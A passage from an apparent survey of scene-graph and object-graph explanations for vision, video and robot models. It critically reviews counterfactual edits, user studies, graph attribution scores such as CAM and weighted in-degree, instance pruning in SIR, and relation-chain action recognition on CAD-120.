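The graph method has an advantage here because it is trained to approximate the distance reported in the table, but it still finds the nearest graph for at most a quarter of the queries. Its clearest gain is on birds, whose graphs have no relationships between separate objects. Each graph has a node for the bird, edges from that node to the bird's parts, and edges from the parts to attributes such as colour and shape. The gain probably comes from recording which part has which attribute and how many birds there are. The set method sometimes chose photographs with extra birds.

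On everyday scenes, where relationships between objects should matter most, the two methods chose the same image for about three quarters of the queries. When they disagreed, the graph method's choices were 3% to 5% closer by graph edit distance. For a surfer riding a board, for example, the graph method chose another man on a board, while the set method chose a man holding one. The set method in these experiments used concepts alone, so the results don't measure how much graphs improve on a set that includes relationships.

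The best evidence for including edges comes from an experiment on 259 web images of people with bicycles or motorbikes. People had sorted the images into "driver" and "pedestrian" by whether someone was riding, so the rule behind the labels was known. Dimitriou and colleagues used a scene graph generator to produce the graphs, then added up the edits from "pedestrian" to "driver" across the whole set. Edits to concepts alone were uninformative (one was to insert wheels, although both classes have vehicles with wheels). A frequent edit to relationships was to insert "riding", which is the correct rule. Edits to whole triples also included inserting (helmet, on, head). Riders often wear helmets, but people had not sorted the images by helmets, and the method cannot distinguish the rule from something that merely accompanies it.

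### Bird graphs as teaching material

Dimitriou and colleagues also tested the explanations on 33 student volunteers, aged 19 to 25, who had no knowledge of bird species. In the first survey, volunteers saw a bird photograph and two counterfactual photographs from different methods, in random order, and chose the better one or answered "can't tell". They preferred the graph method's choice to the set method's in 48.9% of comparisons and the reverse in 19.3%. Against the region-swapping method, the figures were 48.4% and 26.3%. The researchers report that both differences were statistically significant. However, volunteers could judge as many examples as they liked, so a few people may have given many of the answers. The preferences are also evidence only that the explanations seemed plausible, since volunteers could not check which photograph better reflected the classifier's reasoning.

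The second survey measured what people learned. Volunteers first saw unlabelled photographs of two species, called A and B. They then studied pairs of training examples with colours marking the nodes to insert, delete or replace. Finally, they classified the original photographs without help. The 17 who trained on both photographs and graphs got 93.9% right, and the 16 who trained on graphs alone got 89.3%. The earlier region-swapping study had reported 82.1% with different participants.

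The graphs-only result is more informative. Those volunteers had no training photographs, so they must have learned the differences from the graphs and then recognised them in real birds. The group that also had photographs could have learned a good deal from them, and neither group trained on photographs alone.

Dimitriou and colleagues interpret the scores as showing that people understood the classifier, but the task was to identify the species correctly. Someone who learns that one auklet's beak is cone-shaped will do well whether the classifier uses the beak or the background. *VisionLogic* (2025), which explains models with visual concepts rather than graphs, uses a more suitable task, asking participants to predict the model's output and ignore what they think is correct.

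The difference between the two tasks matters most when a model relies on a shortcut. Dimitriou and colleagues chose not to repeat the teaching experiment on everyday scenes, because people already know kitchens from bedrooms. They imagine a set of images in which only the bedrooms have televisions. "Add TV" would appear repeatedly among the edits, and a classifier trained on such data might rely on televisions, but people would ignore the edits and use common sense. They conclude that the explanation would have no value for people. However, it could be the most valuable explanation for someone trying to predict the classifier's mistakes.

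### What the edits establish about the classifier

This method uses the classifier only to supply labels, so two classifiers that agree on every label get identical explanations, even if one of them relies on a source tag. The same is true of any method that draws its graph separately from the model.

Counterfactuals for graph neural networks are on firmer ground. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) defines the counterfactual of a graph $G^F$ as the solution to

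$$\arg\min_{G}\ \text{dist}(G, G^F) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Phi(G) \neq \Phi(G^F).$$

Here the classifier $\Phi$ takes the graph as input, so the constraint means that the edited graph changed its output. In the method of Dimitriou and colleagues, the classifier takes pixels. It labels two existing photographs, and nobody makes the edits and checks the label again. The photographs also differ in things the graphs leave out, such as lighting, and in relationships that annotators recorded for one image but missed in the other. Even if the list of edits accurately describes how the two graphs differ, the labels may differ because of one edit, several together or something not on the list.

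Dimitriou and colleagues counter that small edits can produce unrealistic images. Under the region-swapping method, a Gray Catbird needs only a striped wing to become a Mockingbird. The resulting bird would have a ring around its eye and a grey breast, a combination that no Mockingbird in the dataset has. A real photograph of a Mockingbird avoids this problem. This is a good argument if the goal is to describe the species. But a classifier may well respond to one feature and classify an unrealistic bird as a Mockingbird, in which case the unrealistic edit describes the classifier better than the realistic list of edits does.

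### Making the edits and checking the label

Spanos and colleagues criticise the 2024 method, which several of them also worked on, for assuming without evidence that classifiers use human concepts. Their system, V-CECE, finds a similar image with a different label and computes the smallest set of object changes between the two, ignoring relationships. An image generator then makes these changes one at a time, and the classifier relabels the edited image after each one.

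For a ResNet-18 on Visual Genome, the 2024 method listed an average of 12.18 edits to objects. V-CECE changed the label after about 2.5 edits and succeeded on 96% to 98% of images, which suggests that most of the listed edits were unnecessary. The number of edits needed is not exact, because repainting part of an image can introduce flaws that change the label by themselves. Testing random edits of the same size would show how often that happens.

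On street photographs, where the task was to decide whether a car should stop or move, a DenseNet classifier changed its answer on only 85% to 89% of images before the list of edits ran out. Spanos and colleagues describe the full set of edits as guaranteed to change the label, but this would be true only if the edits reproduced the second photograph exactly.

They also asked volunteers to look at each sequence of edited pictures and mark where the label should change. Volunteers marked the change after 2.21 edits on average, compared with 5.22 for DenseNet. The gap was smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model used as a classifier, with averages of 1.33 edits for volunteers and 2.19 for the model. In one photograph, a car blocks the road, and the first edit removes it. People and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both switched from "stop" to "move" after that edit. DenseNet switched only after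 six edits, by which time the generator had also removed a pavement and a building, so "remove the car" would have been a convincing but wrong explanation of its answer.

This comparison has weaknesses, which Spanos and colleagues partly acknowledge. There were few volunteers, and flaws accumulate over long sequences of edits. Volunteers judged about 60% of DenseNet's final pictures free of visible errors, compared with 81% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. DenseNet may have been responding to damage in the later pictures rather than to the missing building. Either way, removing the car did not change its answer.

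*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) applies a similar check to explanations that vision-language models write themselves. One model, asked when a street photograph was taken, answered "1950s" and gave the cars as its main reason. The test replaces them with cars from the late 1990s and repeats the question. If the model still answers "1950s", the cars were probably not the main reason for its answer. The same procedure would work for scene graphs, with the edit based on a triple from the graph.

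### Explaining a robot's failed grasps

Scene graphs may be more useful for explaining an event in the scene. If a robot can't pick up a credit card because a newspaper is lying on it, the relationship between the two objects is the cause. In *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, Das and Chernova (2021) tested whether such relationships help people without technical training work out what went wrong and how to fix it.

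They collected 188 images of cluttered kitchens, tables and desks from a household simulator, with an average of 13 objects and 30 spatial relationships per image. They trained MotifNet, a scene graph generator, to predict the relationships and one attribute per object, such as "fragile". It chose the right predicate 84.9% of the time, and typically confused "close to" with "near" and "in" with "on" when it was wrong. The generator received the correct bounding boxes and object names, so it would probably do worse on a robot that had to detect the objects itself.

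The simplest explanation listed every relationship that involved the object the robot was trying to pick up. Most of these were true but irrelevant, and they could make the cause hard to find. Das and Chernova therefore trained a second model to rank them. It compares relationships in pairs, using their predicates and the attributes of the objects involved, and predicts whether the first describes the cause better, the second does, or they are equally good. Three random forests (classifiers built from many decision trees) vote on each pair. The relationships with the most votes go into a sentence of the form "The robot could not pick up the credit card because ...". Ties allow the sentence to name more than one cause. The training labels came from the researchers' knowledge of why each grasp had failed.

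The main study recruited 93 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded three who made no mistakes before seeing any explanations. The other 90 were divided equally among six conditions:

- no explanation;
- a short explanation from an earlier system, such as "the credit card is occluded";
- all relationships, from a correct graph;
- all relationships, from the generated graph;
- top-ranked relationships, from a correct graph;
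- top-ranked relationships, from the generated graph.

Each participant diagnosed 16 failures without help and then 16 different ones with the assigned explanation. For each failure, they selected the causes and remedies. Das and Chernova measured how much each person's score improved between the two rounds.

Across all failures, people with ranked explanations improved significantly more at identifying causes than people in the other four conditions, whether the graph was correct or generated (p < 0.001 in each comparison). Ranked explanations also led to the best scores on remedies. Complete lists of relationships helped when the cause was an attribute such as fragility, but less than ranked explanations did. The earlier system's explanations made people worse at diagnosing attribute failures, because that system could only give positions as causes.

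The generated graphs were less helpful on harder problems. Only ranked explanations from correct graphs significantly improved people's diagnosis of failures caused by several spatial relationships together, or their choice of remedy when a single spatial relationship was the cause. Scores on failures caused by several relationships rose in every condition, even without explanations, perhaps because the second set was easier. With 15 people per condition, the study could have missed smaller benefits.

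Because the researchers knew the cause of each failure, they could score people's understanding against it instead of asking which explanation people liked. But the method doesn't examine the robot's planner or its gripper. If a motor had failed, the system would still have named the top-ranked relationship in the scene, and the person would have moved the newspaper without fixing the problem.

### User studies since 2025

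No user study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test scene-graph explanations with labelled relationships. The volunteers in V-CECE judged only edits to objects. *Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* uses the classifier to guide changes to individual objects or parts, but does not name relationships between the objects. Participants in its user study preferred its edits as more meaningful and subtle.

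*Immersive Explainability* (2025), which is closer to the robot study, projects explanations of a robot's navigation onto the objects around it in virtual reality. Participants ranked five objects in the scene more accurately with the explanations (average score 0.52) than without them (0.42). The explanations highlight objects and do not draw a graph, so the study does not show whether naming a relationship would have helped people more than pointing at the object.

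## Weighted object graphs inside image and video models

Some recognition models use an object graph in their own computation, and the explanation is usually a ranking of the graph's nodes or edges. But a high rank doesn't guarantee that an object had much effect on the output, and several of these models also receive the whole image outside the graph.

### Gradient scores on scene graphs

In *Explainability Methods for Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Pope, Kolouri and colleagues (2019) adapted several heatmap methods to graphs and tried them on molecules and on scene graphs from Visual Genome. One network sorted about 7,100 scene graphs into country and urban, and another sorted about 16,300 into indoor and outdoor. The labels came from keywords, such as "farm" and "cow" for country. Each node had 2,048 visual features from the object's bounding box. The researchers represented every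 relationship with the same generic edge, so the networks could not distinguish "riding" from "behind". Both networks did well on test graphs, with AUCs of 0.986 and 0.963.

Each network updates its nodes three times, averages the final node vectors and computes a score for each class. If $F_{k,n}$ is feature $k$ of node $n$ after the last update, $N$ is the number of nodes and $w_k^c$ is the weight of feature $k$ for class $c$, the class score is

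$$y_c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{N}\sum_n F_{k,n} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \Big(\sum_k w_k^c F_{k,n}\Big).$$

The expression in brackets is the contribution of node $n$. Class activation mapping (CAM) sets negative contributions to zero and uses the result as the node's score. Grad-CAM replaces the weights with averaged gradients, so it works at any layer, and at the last layer of these networks it is equivalent to CAM. A simpler method scores each node by how steeply the class score rises with the node's input features. Excitation backpropagation starts with a probability of 1 at the class and passes it backwards, dividing it at each step among the units that contributed positively. A contrastive variant is meant to bring out evidence specific to one class.

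CAM's division of the score is exact, but it divides the score among final node vectors, which already mix information from several objects.

Pope and colleagues compared the methods on three measures. Let $M_0$ and $M_1$ be the sets of nodes that a method highlights for the two classes, and $V$ the set of all nodes.

- *Fidelity* is the drop in accuracy after hiding every node that scores above 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.
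- *Contrastivity* is the share of highlighted nodes that the method highlights for only one class, $|M_0 \,\triangle\, M_1| \,/\, |M_0 \cup M_1|$.
- *Sparsity* is the share of nodes that it highlights for neither class, $1 - |M_0 \cup M_1| / |V|$.

For example, suppose a graph has ten nodes, and a method highlights four for "indoor" and three for "outdoor", with one node in both sets. Five of the six highlighted nodes are highlighted for only one class, so contrastivity is 83%. Four of the ten nodes are not highlighted for either class, so sparsity is 40%. Fidelity in this sense is close to comprehensiveness and differs from what Jacovi and Goldberg call fidelity.

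In each cell below, the first figure is for country and urban scenes and the second for indoor and outdoor scenes.

| Method | Fidelity | Contrastivity (%) | Sparsity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.40 / 0.40 | 0.02 / 0.18 | 11.67 / 14.23 |
| CAM and Grad-CAM | 0.25 / 0.25 | 99.99 / 100.00 | 2.82 / 2.62 |
| Grad-CAM averaged over layers | 0.26 / 0.24 | 58.41 / 59.93 | 0.57 / 0.63 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.12 / 0.06 | 29.68 / 68.35 | 60.92 / 64.31 |
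| Contrastive variant | 0.07 / 0.04 | 81.46 / 73.41 | 59.35 / 76.31 |

Pope and colleagues recommend Grad-CAM for graphs of moderate size and the contrastive variant for large graphs, where a reader needs a short list. The fidelity scores are hard to compare because each method hides a different number of nodes. The gradient method highlights all but 12% to 14% of the nodes, and almost the same ones for both classes, so its test hides more than 85% of the objects on average. Most classifiers would do badly with so few objects left. CAM's near-perfect contrastivity is probably also partly automatic, since evidence for one of two classes tends to be evidence against the other. A fairer test would hide the same number of nodes for every method and include a random choice as a baseline.

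### Ranking objects by weighted in-degree

A network that computes its own edge weights offers a ranking without any gradients. Gkalelis, Goulas and colleagues (2021), in *ObjectGraphs*, used such weights to explain how a model recognises events in video, such as weddings and birthday parties. Their system samples nine frames from each video and detects 50 objects in each frame. Another pretrained network turns each object's region into a vector $x_k$ of 2,048 numbers. ObjectGraphs then computes a similarity score $S_{lk}$ for every ordered pair of objects, using two learned transformations of their vectors, and converts the scores into an adjacency matrix, the table of edge weights:

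$$A_{lk} = \frac{S_{lk}^2}{\sum_{j} S_{lj}^2}.$$

Row $l$ adds up to 1 and determines how much each object contributes when the graph network updates object $l$'s vector. After two updates, the system averages the object vectors and joins the result to a vector for the whole frame. An LSTM, a network that processes sequences, combines the nine frames, and a final classifier predicts the event.

The explanation ranks each object by its *weighted in-degree*, the sum of its column in the matrix:

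$$\gamma_k = \sum_l A_{lk}.$$

Suppose a frame contains a person, a horse and a fence. If the person's similarity scores with itself, the horse and the fence are 2, 4 and 0, their squares are 4, 16 and 0, and dividing by their sum, 20, gives weights of 0.2, 0.8 and 0. If the horse's scores, in the same order, are 3, 0 and −1, its weights are 0.9, 0 and 0.1. Squaring removes the sign, so a score of −1 has the same effect as a score of 1. If the fence's scores are 1, 3 and 0, the full matrix is as follows.

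| Object being updated | Weight on person | Weight on horse | Weight on fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Horse | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fence | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| **In-degree** | **1.2** | **1.7** | **0.1** |

The horse ranks first, then the person, and the fence matters little. In-degrees always add up to the number of objects, so a value above 1 is above average.

In 2021, ObjectGraphs had the best published results on two sets of event videos. On FCVID, which has about 91,000 YouTube videos in 239 categories, its mean average precision was 84.6%, compared with the previous best of 84.4%. On the much smaller YLI-MED, its accuracy was 83.6%, compared with the previous best of 79.5%.

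The evidence for its explanations consists of examples. In a wedding video, the top-ranked objects included a couple, men and a woman, while the objects that the detector was most confident about were mostly unrelated to the wedding. In another video, the system mistook a woodworking project for a skateboarding trick, and the top-ranked objects were "skate park" and "skatepark". Gkalelis and colleagues attribute the error to the shape of the wooden roof, which looks like a skate ramp. The object names are a useful clue, but they come from the detector, and the event classifier never receives them. The system recognised one video correctly even though the detector had labelled a highly ranked skater "dog".

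### From edge weights to influence

The case for in-degree is that multiplying by the matrix amplifies the contribution of some objects and reduces that of others. A simplified network shows how far this holds. With one update, no non-linear steps and $K$ objects, the average of the updated vectors is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_l \sum_k A_{lk}\, x_k W = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \gamma_k\, x_k W,$$

where $W$ is a learned matrix. In-degree is then exactly the weight with which an object's features enter the average. But ObjectGraphs updates its nodes twice. Leaving out the non-linear steps again, the weight of object $k$ becomes $\sum_l \gamma_l A_{lk}$, which in the example is 1.78 for the person, 1.05 for the horse and 0.17 for the fence. The person now ranks above the horse, although the matrix is the same.

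Even the corrected weights would not measure an object's influence on the predicted event. Object features with a large weight can raise the event's score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and in-degree is unsigned, so it cannot distinguish these cases.

The whole-frame vector is a further complication because it reaches the classifier without passing through the graph. When Gkalelis and colleagues removed the objects and the graph, mean average precision on FCVID was still 80.6%. Adding object features without a graph raised it to 82.9%, and the complete system reached 84.2% under the same training procedure. The graph therefore improves recognition, but the model can recognise most events without it. The object ranking would still put a guest at the top even if the system recognised a wedding mainly from the look of the church.

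### Whether the top frames are enough

*ViGAT* (Gkalelis, Daskalakis and Mezaris, 2022), the successor to ObjectGraphs, ranks frames as well as objects. It replaces the LSTM with attention between frames, which gives the frames their own adjacency matrix. ViGAT computes one in-degree for each frame from whole-frame features and another from the features of the frame's objects, then averages the two. It also extracts object and frame features with a stronger pretrained network, a Vision Transformer.

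ViGAT raised mean average precision on FCVID to 88.1%, or to 86.0% when it used the same type of feature network as ObjectGraphs. It also reached 88.1% on ActivityNet, a set of longer videos, where the previous best was 87.4%. On MiniKinetics, a set of ten-second clips, a version with only object features was 4.58 percentage points more accurate than one with only whole-frame features. Using both added another 1.66 points. This suggests that object features are more useful than whole-frame features in ViGAT, at least on short clips.

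To test the ranking of frames, Gkalelis and colleagues represented each ActivityNet video by 120 frames, then kept only the 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 or 20 with the highest in-degrees. They measured how far the model's confidence in its original prediction fell, how often it rose, and how much accuracy the model lost. They also removed the top frames and measured the loss of accuracy with the rest. They compared their ranking with randomly chosen frames and with Pope and colleagues' adaptation of Grad-CAM to graphs.

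In-degree did better than both on every measure. With a single frame, it beat Grad-CAM by about 25 percentage points on the average fall in confidence, 9 on how often confidence rose and 18 on lost accuracy. Grad-CAM was close to random when the model had only the top frames, but clearly better than random when those frames were removed. So a method can find frames that the model needs without finding a few that are enough on their own.

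These results are the best evidence here that learned weights track something the model uses. The single-frame test shows that highly weighted frames contain enough to recognise the event, but the model may have relied on other frames when it had all 120. With one frame left, each frame-level matrix shrinks to the single number 1, so the weights that produced the ranking no longer affect the result. The removal test is closer to a test of reliance, but it measures accuracy against the correct label, so it misses cases in which the model changes from one wrong answer to another.

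Gkalelis and colleagues did not run a comparable test of the object rankings. In one example, ViGAT misclassified "removing ice from car" as "shovelling snow". Its top-ranked objects included a person and snow, and the detector had missed the car. They conclude that the missing car caused the error. This is plausible, but the whole-frame features could still have contained information about the car. Adding a box for the car and rerunning the model would show whether the missing detection caused the error.

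### Pruning the graph before a robot acts

Ranking leaves every object in the computation, so even a low-ranked object can affect the output. *SIR* (Mattes, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) removes objects instead. Its system, Structured Image Representations, controls a simulated robot that has learned kitchen tasks from demonstrations. The system starts with a graph that connects every object to every other. Each node contains the visual features and coordinates of the object's box, and each edge contains a distance.

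A scoring network gives each object a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the instruction, such as closing a door. The system keeps the $k$ objects with the highest scores and sets the weight $w$ of the others to zero. Each edge between objects $u$ and $v$ then gets the weight $w_u w_v$, so a removed object can't pass information to its neighbours. After two rounds of updates, the system averages the remaining nodes in proportion to their weights:

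$$g = \frac{\sum_n w_n X_n}{\text{number of objects kept}},$$

where $X_n$ is the final vector of object $n$. The part that generates the robot's movements receives only $g$ and the instruction.

The order of these steps matters. Many earlier methods select nodes during or after the updates, when information from the discarded nodes may already have spread to the others. Mattes and colleagues argue that it is then uncertain which nodes contributed. The same objection applies to in-degree and CAM. Pruning first largely avoids this problem, although a discarded object can still have an indirect effect because its score helps determine which objects make the top $k$.

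To help the model learn what to prune, training includes a term that spreads the scores evenly between 0 and 1. Without it, the success rate was only 9.60%. Another term favours objects relevant to the instruction, and $k$ depends on how many such objects the task has. A "top-k" version leaves out this guidance. The table gives average success rates on 24 tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen, with and without three to nine extra objects that were absent from training.

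| Input to the robot's policy | Ordinary scenes | With extra objects |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 14.81% | 11.52% |
| Fully connected graph | 16.98% | 16.29% |
| Top-k graph | 18.44% | 15.54% |
| SIR | 19.50% | 19.23% |

All these rates are low, and the gains are uneven. SIR succeeded on 48.5% of tasks with taps and spouts, compared with 23.7% for the image policy, but it almost never succeeded at picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Pruning doesn't explain SIR's robustness to extra objects, since the unpruned graph was nearly as robust and the top-k graph was not.

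The graphs depended on correct object outlines from the simulator. When Mattes and colleagues switched two policies with unpruned graphs to outlines predicted by a detector, success fell from about 16% to about 12%, below the image policy's rate. They had not trained either policy on predicted outlines, which may explain part of the drop. On a second benchmark, CALVIN, the top-k policy completed an average of 1.4 out of five tasks, and the image policy completed 1.5.

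The subgraphs were most informative when they looked wrong. When the task was to close a single door, SIR kept almost nothing except the robot's own base and gripper. It consistently left out the cabinet and the microwave, even though one of them had the door the robot needed to close, and still succeeded 65.5% of the time. The top-k version usually kept both and succeeded 60% of the time. Mattes and colleagues infer that doors in the training data were in such predictable places that the robot could repeat a fixed movement. They add that a language model choosing the relevant objects in advance would have included the door and hidden this flaw, which would have made its choice plausible but unfaithful.

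The inference is reasonable, but the picture of the gripper may include part of the door when they are close together. Moving the door somewhere unusual would test whether the robot repeats the same movement.

An object's presence in a subgraph is weaker evidence than its absence, because the system has to fill all $k$ places even if two objects would be enough. For closing a drawer, the top-k version regularly kept the oven, a window and the microwave, but kept the drawer only 11% of the time. Mattes and colleagues suspect that it relied on accidental correlations. The oven and window might indicate where the drawer is, or they might only be filling places. On three other tasks, SIR always kept the gripper and base, but its other choices changed after retraining from a different random start, so at least some of those objects were probably interchangeable.

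### Edges with a strength but no name

These explanations show that two objects mattered together, but not how they were related. In the three-object example, the large weights between person and horse could equally mean that the person is riding the horse or standing beside it. Pope and colleagues discarded the names of relationships that annotators had supplied. ObjectGraphs and ViGAT have no such names, and they compute edge weights from the objects' appearance, not from the positions of their boxes. If someone rearranged the objects in a frame without changing how each one looked, the weights would stay the same. In practice, the boxes of touching objects overlap, so each object's features may include some evidence of contact.

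SIR's edges carry distances, but each edge's weight is the product of its two objects' weights, so it adds no information to the list of objects the system kept. Attribution on graphs with named relationships can provide more information, as in later work on household actions and driving scenes.

How much this matters depends on the task. A couple and a crowd of guests are strong evidence of a wedding, but a person, snow and a car could mean that someone is clearing a windscreen or shovelling a drive.

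The edges may also connect things that have no relationship in the scene. *Explaining Vision GNNs* (Chaidos, Dimitriou and colleagues, 2025) examines ViG, an image classifier that divides a photograph into 196 square patches and connects each patch to those with the most similar features. ViG rebuilds this graph at every layer. In a photograph of several dogs, the second layer connected a patch on one dog's face to neighbouring parts of the same dog, and the third layer connected it to the faces of other dogs. These edges mean only that the patches have similar features in the network, so it would be wrong to interpret them as a relationship between the dogs.

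## Household actions explained by changes between objects

Many household actions change how two objects are related. When a person picks up a cup, the hand goes from not holding it to holding it, and when the person drinks, the cup comes into contact with the head. A system that recognises actions from such changes can explain its result by naming the relation that changed, unlike ObjectGraphs and ViGAT, whose weights don't name relations.

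Two systems explain household actions by changes between objects on CAD-120, a set of 124 videos in which four people perform ten everyday activities, such as making cereal or taking medicine. Zhuo, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Video Action Reasoning via Prior Knowledge and State Transitions*, match the changes against definitions that people wrote. Hua, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Explainable Action Recognition by Salient Qualitative Spatial Object Relation Chains*, learn from examples which changes matter. In both systems, the final step receives only the names of objects and relations, so the kitchen's appearance can't directly affect the predicted action.

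### Matching changes to written definitions

The original CAD-120 labels describe whole activities. Zhuo and colleagues relabelled the videos with shorter actions, which gave 551 clips, and wrote a definition for each action.

| Action | Objects | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick | hand and any of ten objects | not holding | holding |
| Place | hand and any of ten objects | holding | not holding |
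| Drink | head and cup or bottle | apart | contacting |
| Eat | head and apple or bowl | apart | contacting |
| Microwave food | microwave and cup, box or bowl | separate | containing |
| Take food | microwave and cup, box or bowl | containing | separate |
| Clean | microwave and cloth | separate | containing |
| Open | medicine box, microwave or bottle | closed | open |
| Close | medicine box, microwave or bottle | open | closed |

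A tenth label, "null", covers everything else.

A person marks the objects in a few frames of a video, and a tracker follows them through the rest. In each frame, one neural network classifies objects such as a microwave as open or closed, and another predicts a relationship for each relevant pair of objects. This gives one scene graph per frame, and the tracker links the graphs over time.

In one video, a man drinks from a cup and then eats an apple. The relationship network receives the names "head" and "cup" and the visual features of the combined box around both. At first it outputs "apart". A filter with a five-frame window replaces brief flickers with the last stable value. At frame 70, the relationship changes to "contacting". A small classifier then receives the two object names, the old relationship and the new one, and outputs "drink". Zhuo and colleagues trained this classifier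 on the definitions, without any videos of actions, so it works much like a lookup in the table.

The explanation is that head 1 and cup 2 were apart and then came into contact at frame 70, and the boxes show where. The system also detects that hand 1 picked up the cup at frame 35. At frame 180, it detects hand 1 putting the cup down and hand 2 picking up the apple. It can report both actions at once because it checks each pair of objects separately.

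On clips with one action each, the graph system had an average recall of 80%, meaning that it detected 80% of the actions people performed. TSN, a neural network that combines appearance and motion, reached 77%. This comparison favours the graph system because it can report several actions per clip, while TSN reports one, and extra wrong answers don't lower recall. They do lower precision, the share of reported actions that are correct, and the graph system's average precision was only 52%. The recall averages also count every action equally, although "null" has 161 clips and "clean" has 10. Weighting the actions by their number of clips puts TSN ahead, at roughly 83% to 81%.

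Precision was low even though the two networks chose the right state or relationship 94% of the time. A clip has dozens of frames and often several pairs of objects, and any error that lasts long enough to pass the filter produces a false change. In one frame, the network labelled a hand as holding a bowl when the hand was only very close to it. If that error persisted, the system would report a false "pick" when the error began and a false "place" when it ended. In another frame, the network labelled a closed microwave as open while a girl was standing in front of it.

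When the system wrongly reports a "pick", it gives the same kind of explanation as for a real one, such as that the relation between hand and bowl changed from "not holding" to "holding". This explanation is faithful, because that change led the system to report "pick", but it is false about the scene. People can check it against the video, since it names two objects and a moment. It doesn't explain why the network chose "holding". The object names may have influenced that choice, because including them raised the network's accuracy from 82% to 94%. Some of this gain is probably harmless, since the names also determine which relationships are possible. For example, a microwave can contain a cup but can't hold one.

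### Rules learned from airport videos

Definitions like these are easy to read, but somebody has to write a new set for every setting. Dubba, Cohn and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Relational Event Models from Video*, instead learned such rules from labelled examples. An earlier version of this work appeared as *Event Model Learning from Complex Videos using ILP* (2010). Learned event definitions date back to at least 2002, when Fern, Givan and Siskind described a system that learned simple events such as stacking from short indoor videos with few objects. Dubba and colleagues worked with 15 recordings of aircraft being serviced at an airport, each about an hour long and filmed by six cameras.

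The relations come from the Region Connection Calculus (RCC), which describes qualitatively how two regions overlap. Its original version has eight relations. Two regions can be disconnected, touch at the edge, partly overlap or coincide. The other four relations describe one region inside the other, and differ by which region is inside and whether it touches the other's boundary. Dubba and colleagues reduced these eight to three relations between boxes: no shared pixels, one box entirely inside the other, and everything else, which they called "touch".

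Annotators marked roughly where and when each event happened, but not which objects took part. To learn a rule, the program starts with an empty one, which matches everything, and adds conditions that improve its score:

$$\text{score}(H) = \gamma p - (\varrho n + l + v).$$

Here $p$ is the number of event examples that rule $H$ matches, $n is the number of times it matches elsewhere in the videos, $l$ is its length, and $v$ is its number of variables, which stand for objects and time intervals. The weights $\gamma$ and $\varrho$ balance missed events against false alarms. The program can also generalize an object's type, for example from "ground power unit" to "light vehicle", because the detector often confused similar vehicles.

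Under one learned rule, an aircraft arrives when it is disconnected from the arrival zone during one interval and touches the zone during the next. This is a sensible description. A rule for loading baggage at the rear of the aircraft is much stranger. It requires one vehicle to stop touching a certain zone just as a heavy vehicle starts touching it, and it includes neither baggage nor an aircraft. The explanation is faithful because the system applies exactly this rule, but few people would accept it as a reason.

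The rules also produced many false alarms. Precision was between 1% and 34% for ten of the eleven airport events, and the eleventh had only three examples. Results were worst for arrivals, with a recall of 36% and a precision of 1%. The system sometimes recognised a departure before the aircraft had arrived, because each rule covers one event in isolation.

Learned rules still did better than rules written by airport experts. When both used the same set of relations, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.16 for the learned rules and 0.05 for the experts' rules. However, each of the experts' rules had only one condition, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a carefully written rule could achieve.

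Tracking errors caused some of the excess rules. If the tracker lost an aircraft just before it touched the arrival zone, that example no longer fitted the sensible rule, and the program learned another rule to cover it. In a further experiment, the program could instead assume that the tracker had missed a fact, if the assumption was physically possible and didn't require too many invented facts. The number of arrival rules fell from five to two. Precision, which started much higher than in the main experiment, rose from 26% to 32%, while recall fell from 38% to 33%.

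Overlap can't describe every event. If one person is chasing another, the two are disconnected throughout, as they would be if both were standing still. Dubba and colleagues therefore used relations of movement, such as one object approaching another, for a second set of videos, which show 48 actions including chasing and snatching. On videos outside the training set, average recall was 59% and precision 25%. The rules scored 0.04 on a measure where random guessing scores 0 and a perfect system scores 1, compared with 0.21 for a neural network that worked from pixels.

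### Turning videos into relation chains

Hua and colleagues kept the relations but replaced the rules with a neural network that weighs them. Their introductory example is a car entering a parking space. The car and the space are first disconnected, then they partly overlap, and finally the car is inside the space. As a relation chain, this is

$$\text{car} - \text{space} - \text{dc} - \text{po} - \text{pp},$$

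where dc means disconnected, po means partly overlapping and pp ("proper part") means that the first region is inside the second. Generally, a chain consists of two object categories followed by one or more relations, with no relation repeated twice in a row.

The household experiments use RCC-4, a version of RCC with four relations: dc, po, pp and its inverse ppi, which holds when the second region is inside the first. In a preliminary test, RCC-4 gave better action recognition than other versions of RCC, and better than distance or direction alone.

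Zhuo and colleagues need a network to choose relationships, but Hua and colleagues compute each one from the objects' bounding boxes, so anyone with the boxes can reproduce it. However, boxes in a flat picture can overlap even when the objects are far apart. A hand passing in front of a distant bowl therefore produces the same chain as a hand reaching for it.

The system then lists every chain possible with the given objects, relations and maximum length. It describes a clip as a vector $x$, with a 1 for each chain that occurs and a 0 for each that doesn't. Each short clip in the relabelled dataset gets one vector. The original videos are about ten times as long, so the system cuts each video into ten clips and gives each clip its own vector.

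### Weighing chains together

A single chain can be ambiguous. If a car goes from disconnected to partly overlapping with a parking space, it may be parking or only clipping the corner as it drives past. If it also goes from partly overlapping to inside, it is probably parking. The system therefore scores each chain by the company it keeps, using a learned matrix $M$ with one number for every pair of chains:

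$$s = Mx, \qquad s'_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}, \qquad x^{\text{new}}_i = s'_i\, x_i.$$

The first step adds up the support that each chain gets from the chains present in the clip. The second, a softmax, converts these sums into positive numbers that add up to 1, which Hua and colleagues call saliency scores. The last step multiplies the scores by the original vector, which sets the weight of every absent chain back to zero. Ordinary neural network layers then predict the action from $x^{\text{new}}$, and training adjusts $M$ together with those layers.

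Suppose there are only two possible chains. In the first, the car and the space go from disconnected to overlapping. In the second, they go from overlapping to inside. Each supports the other but not itself:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

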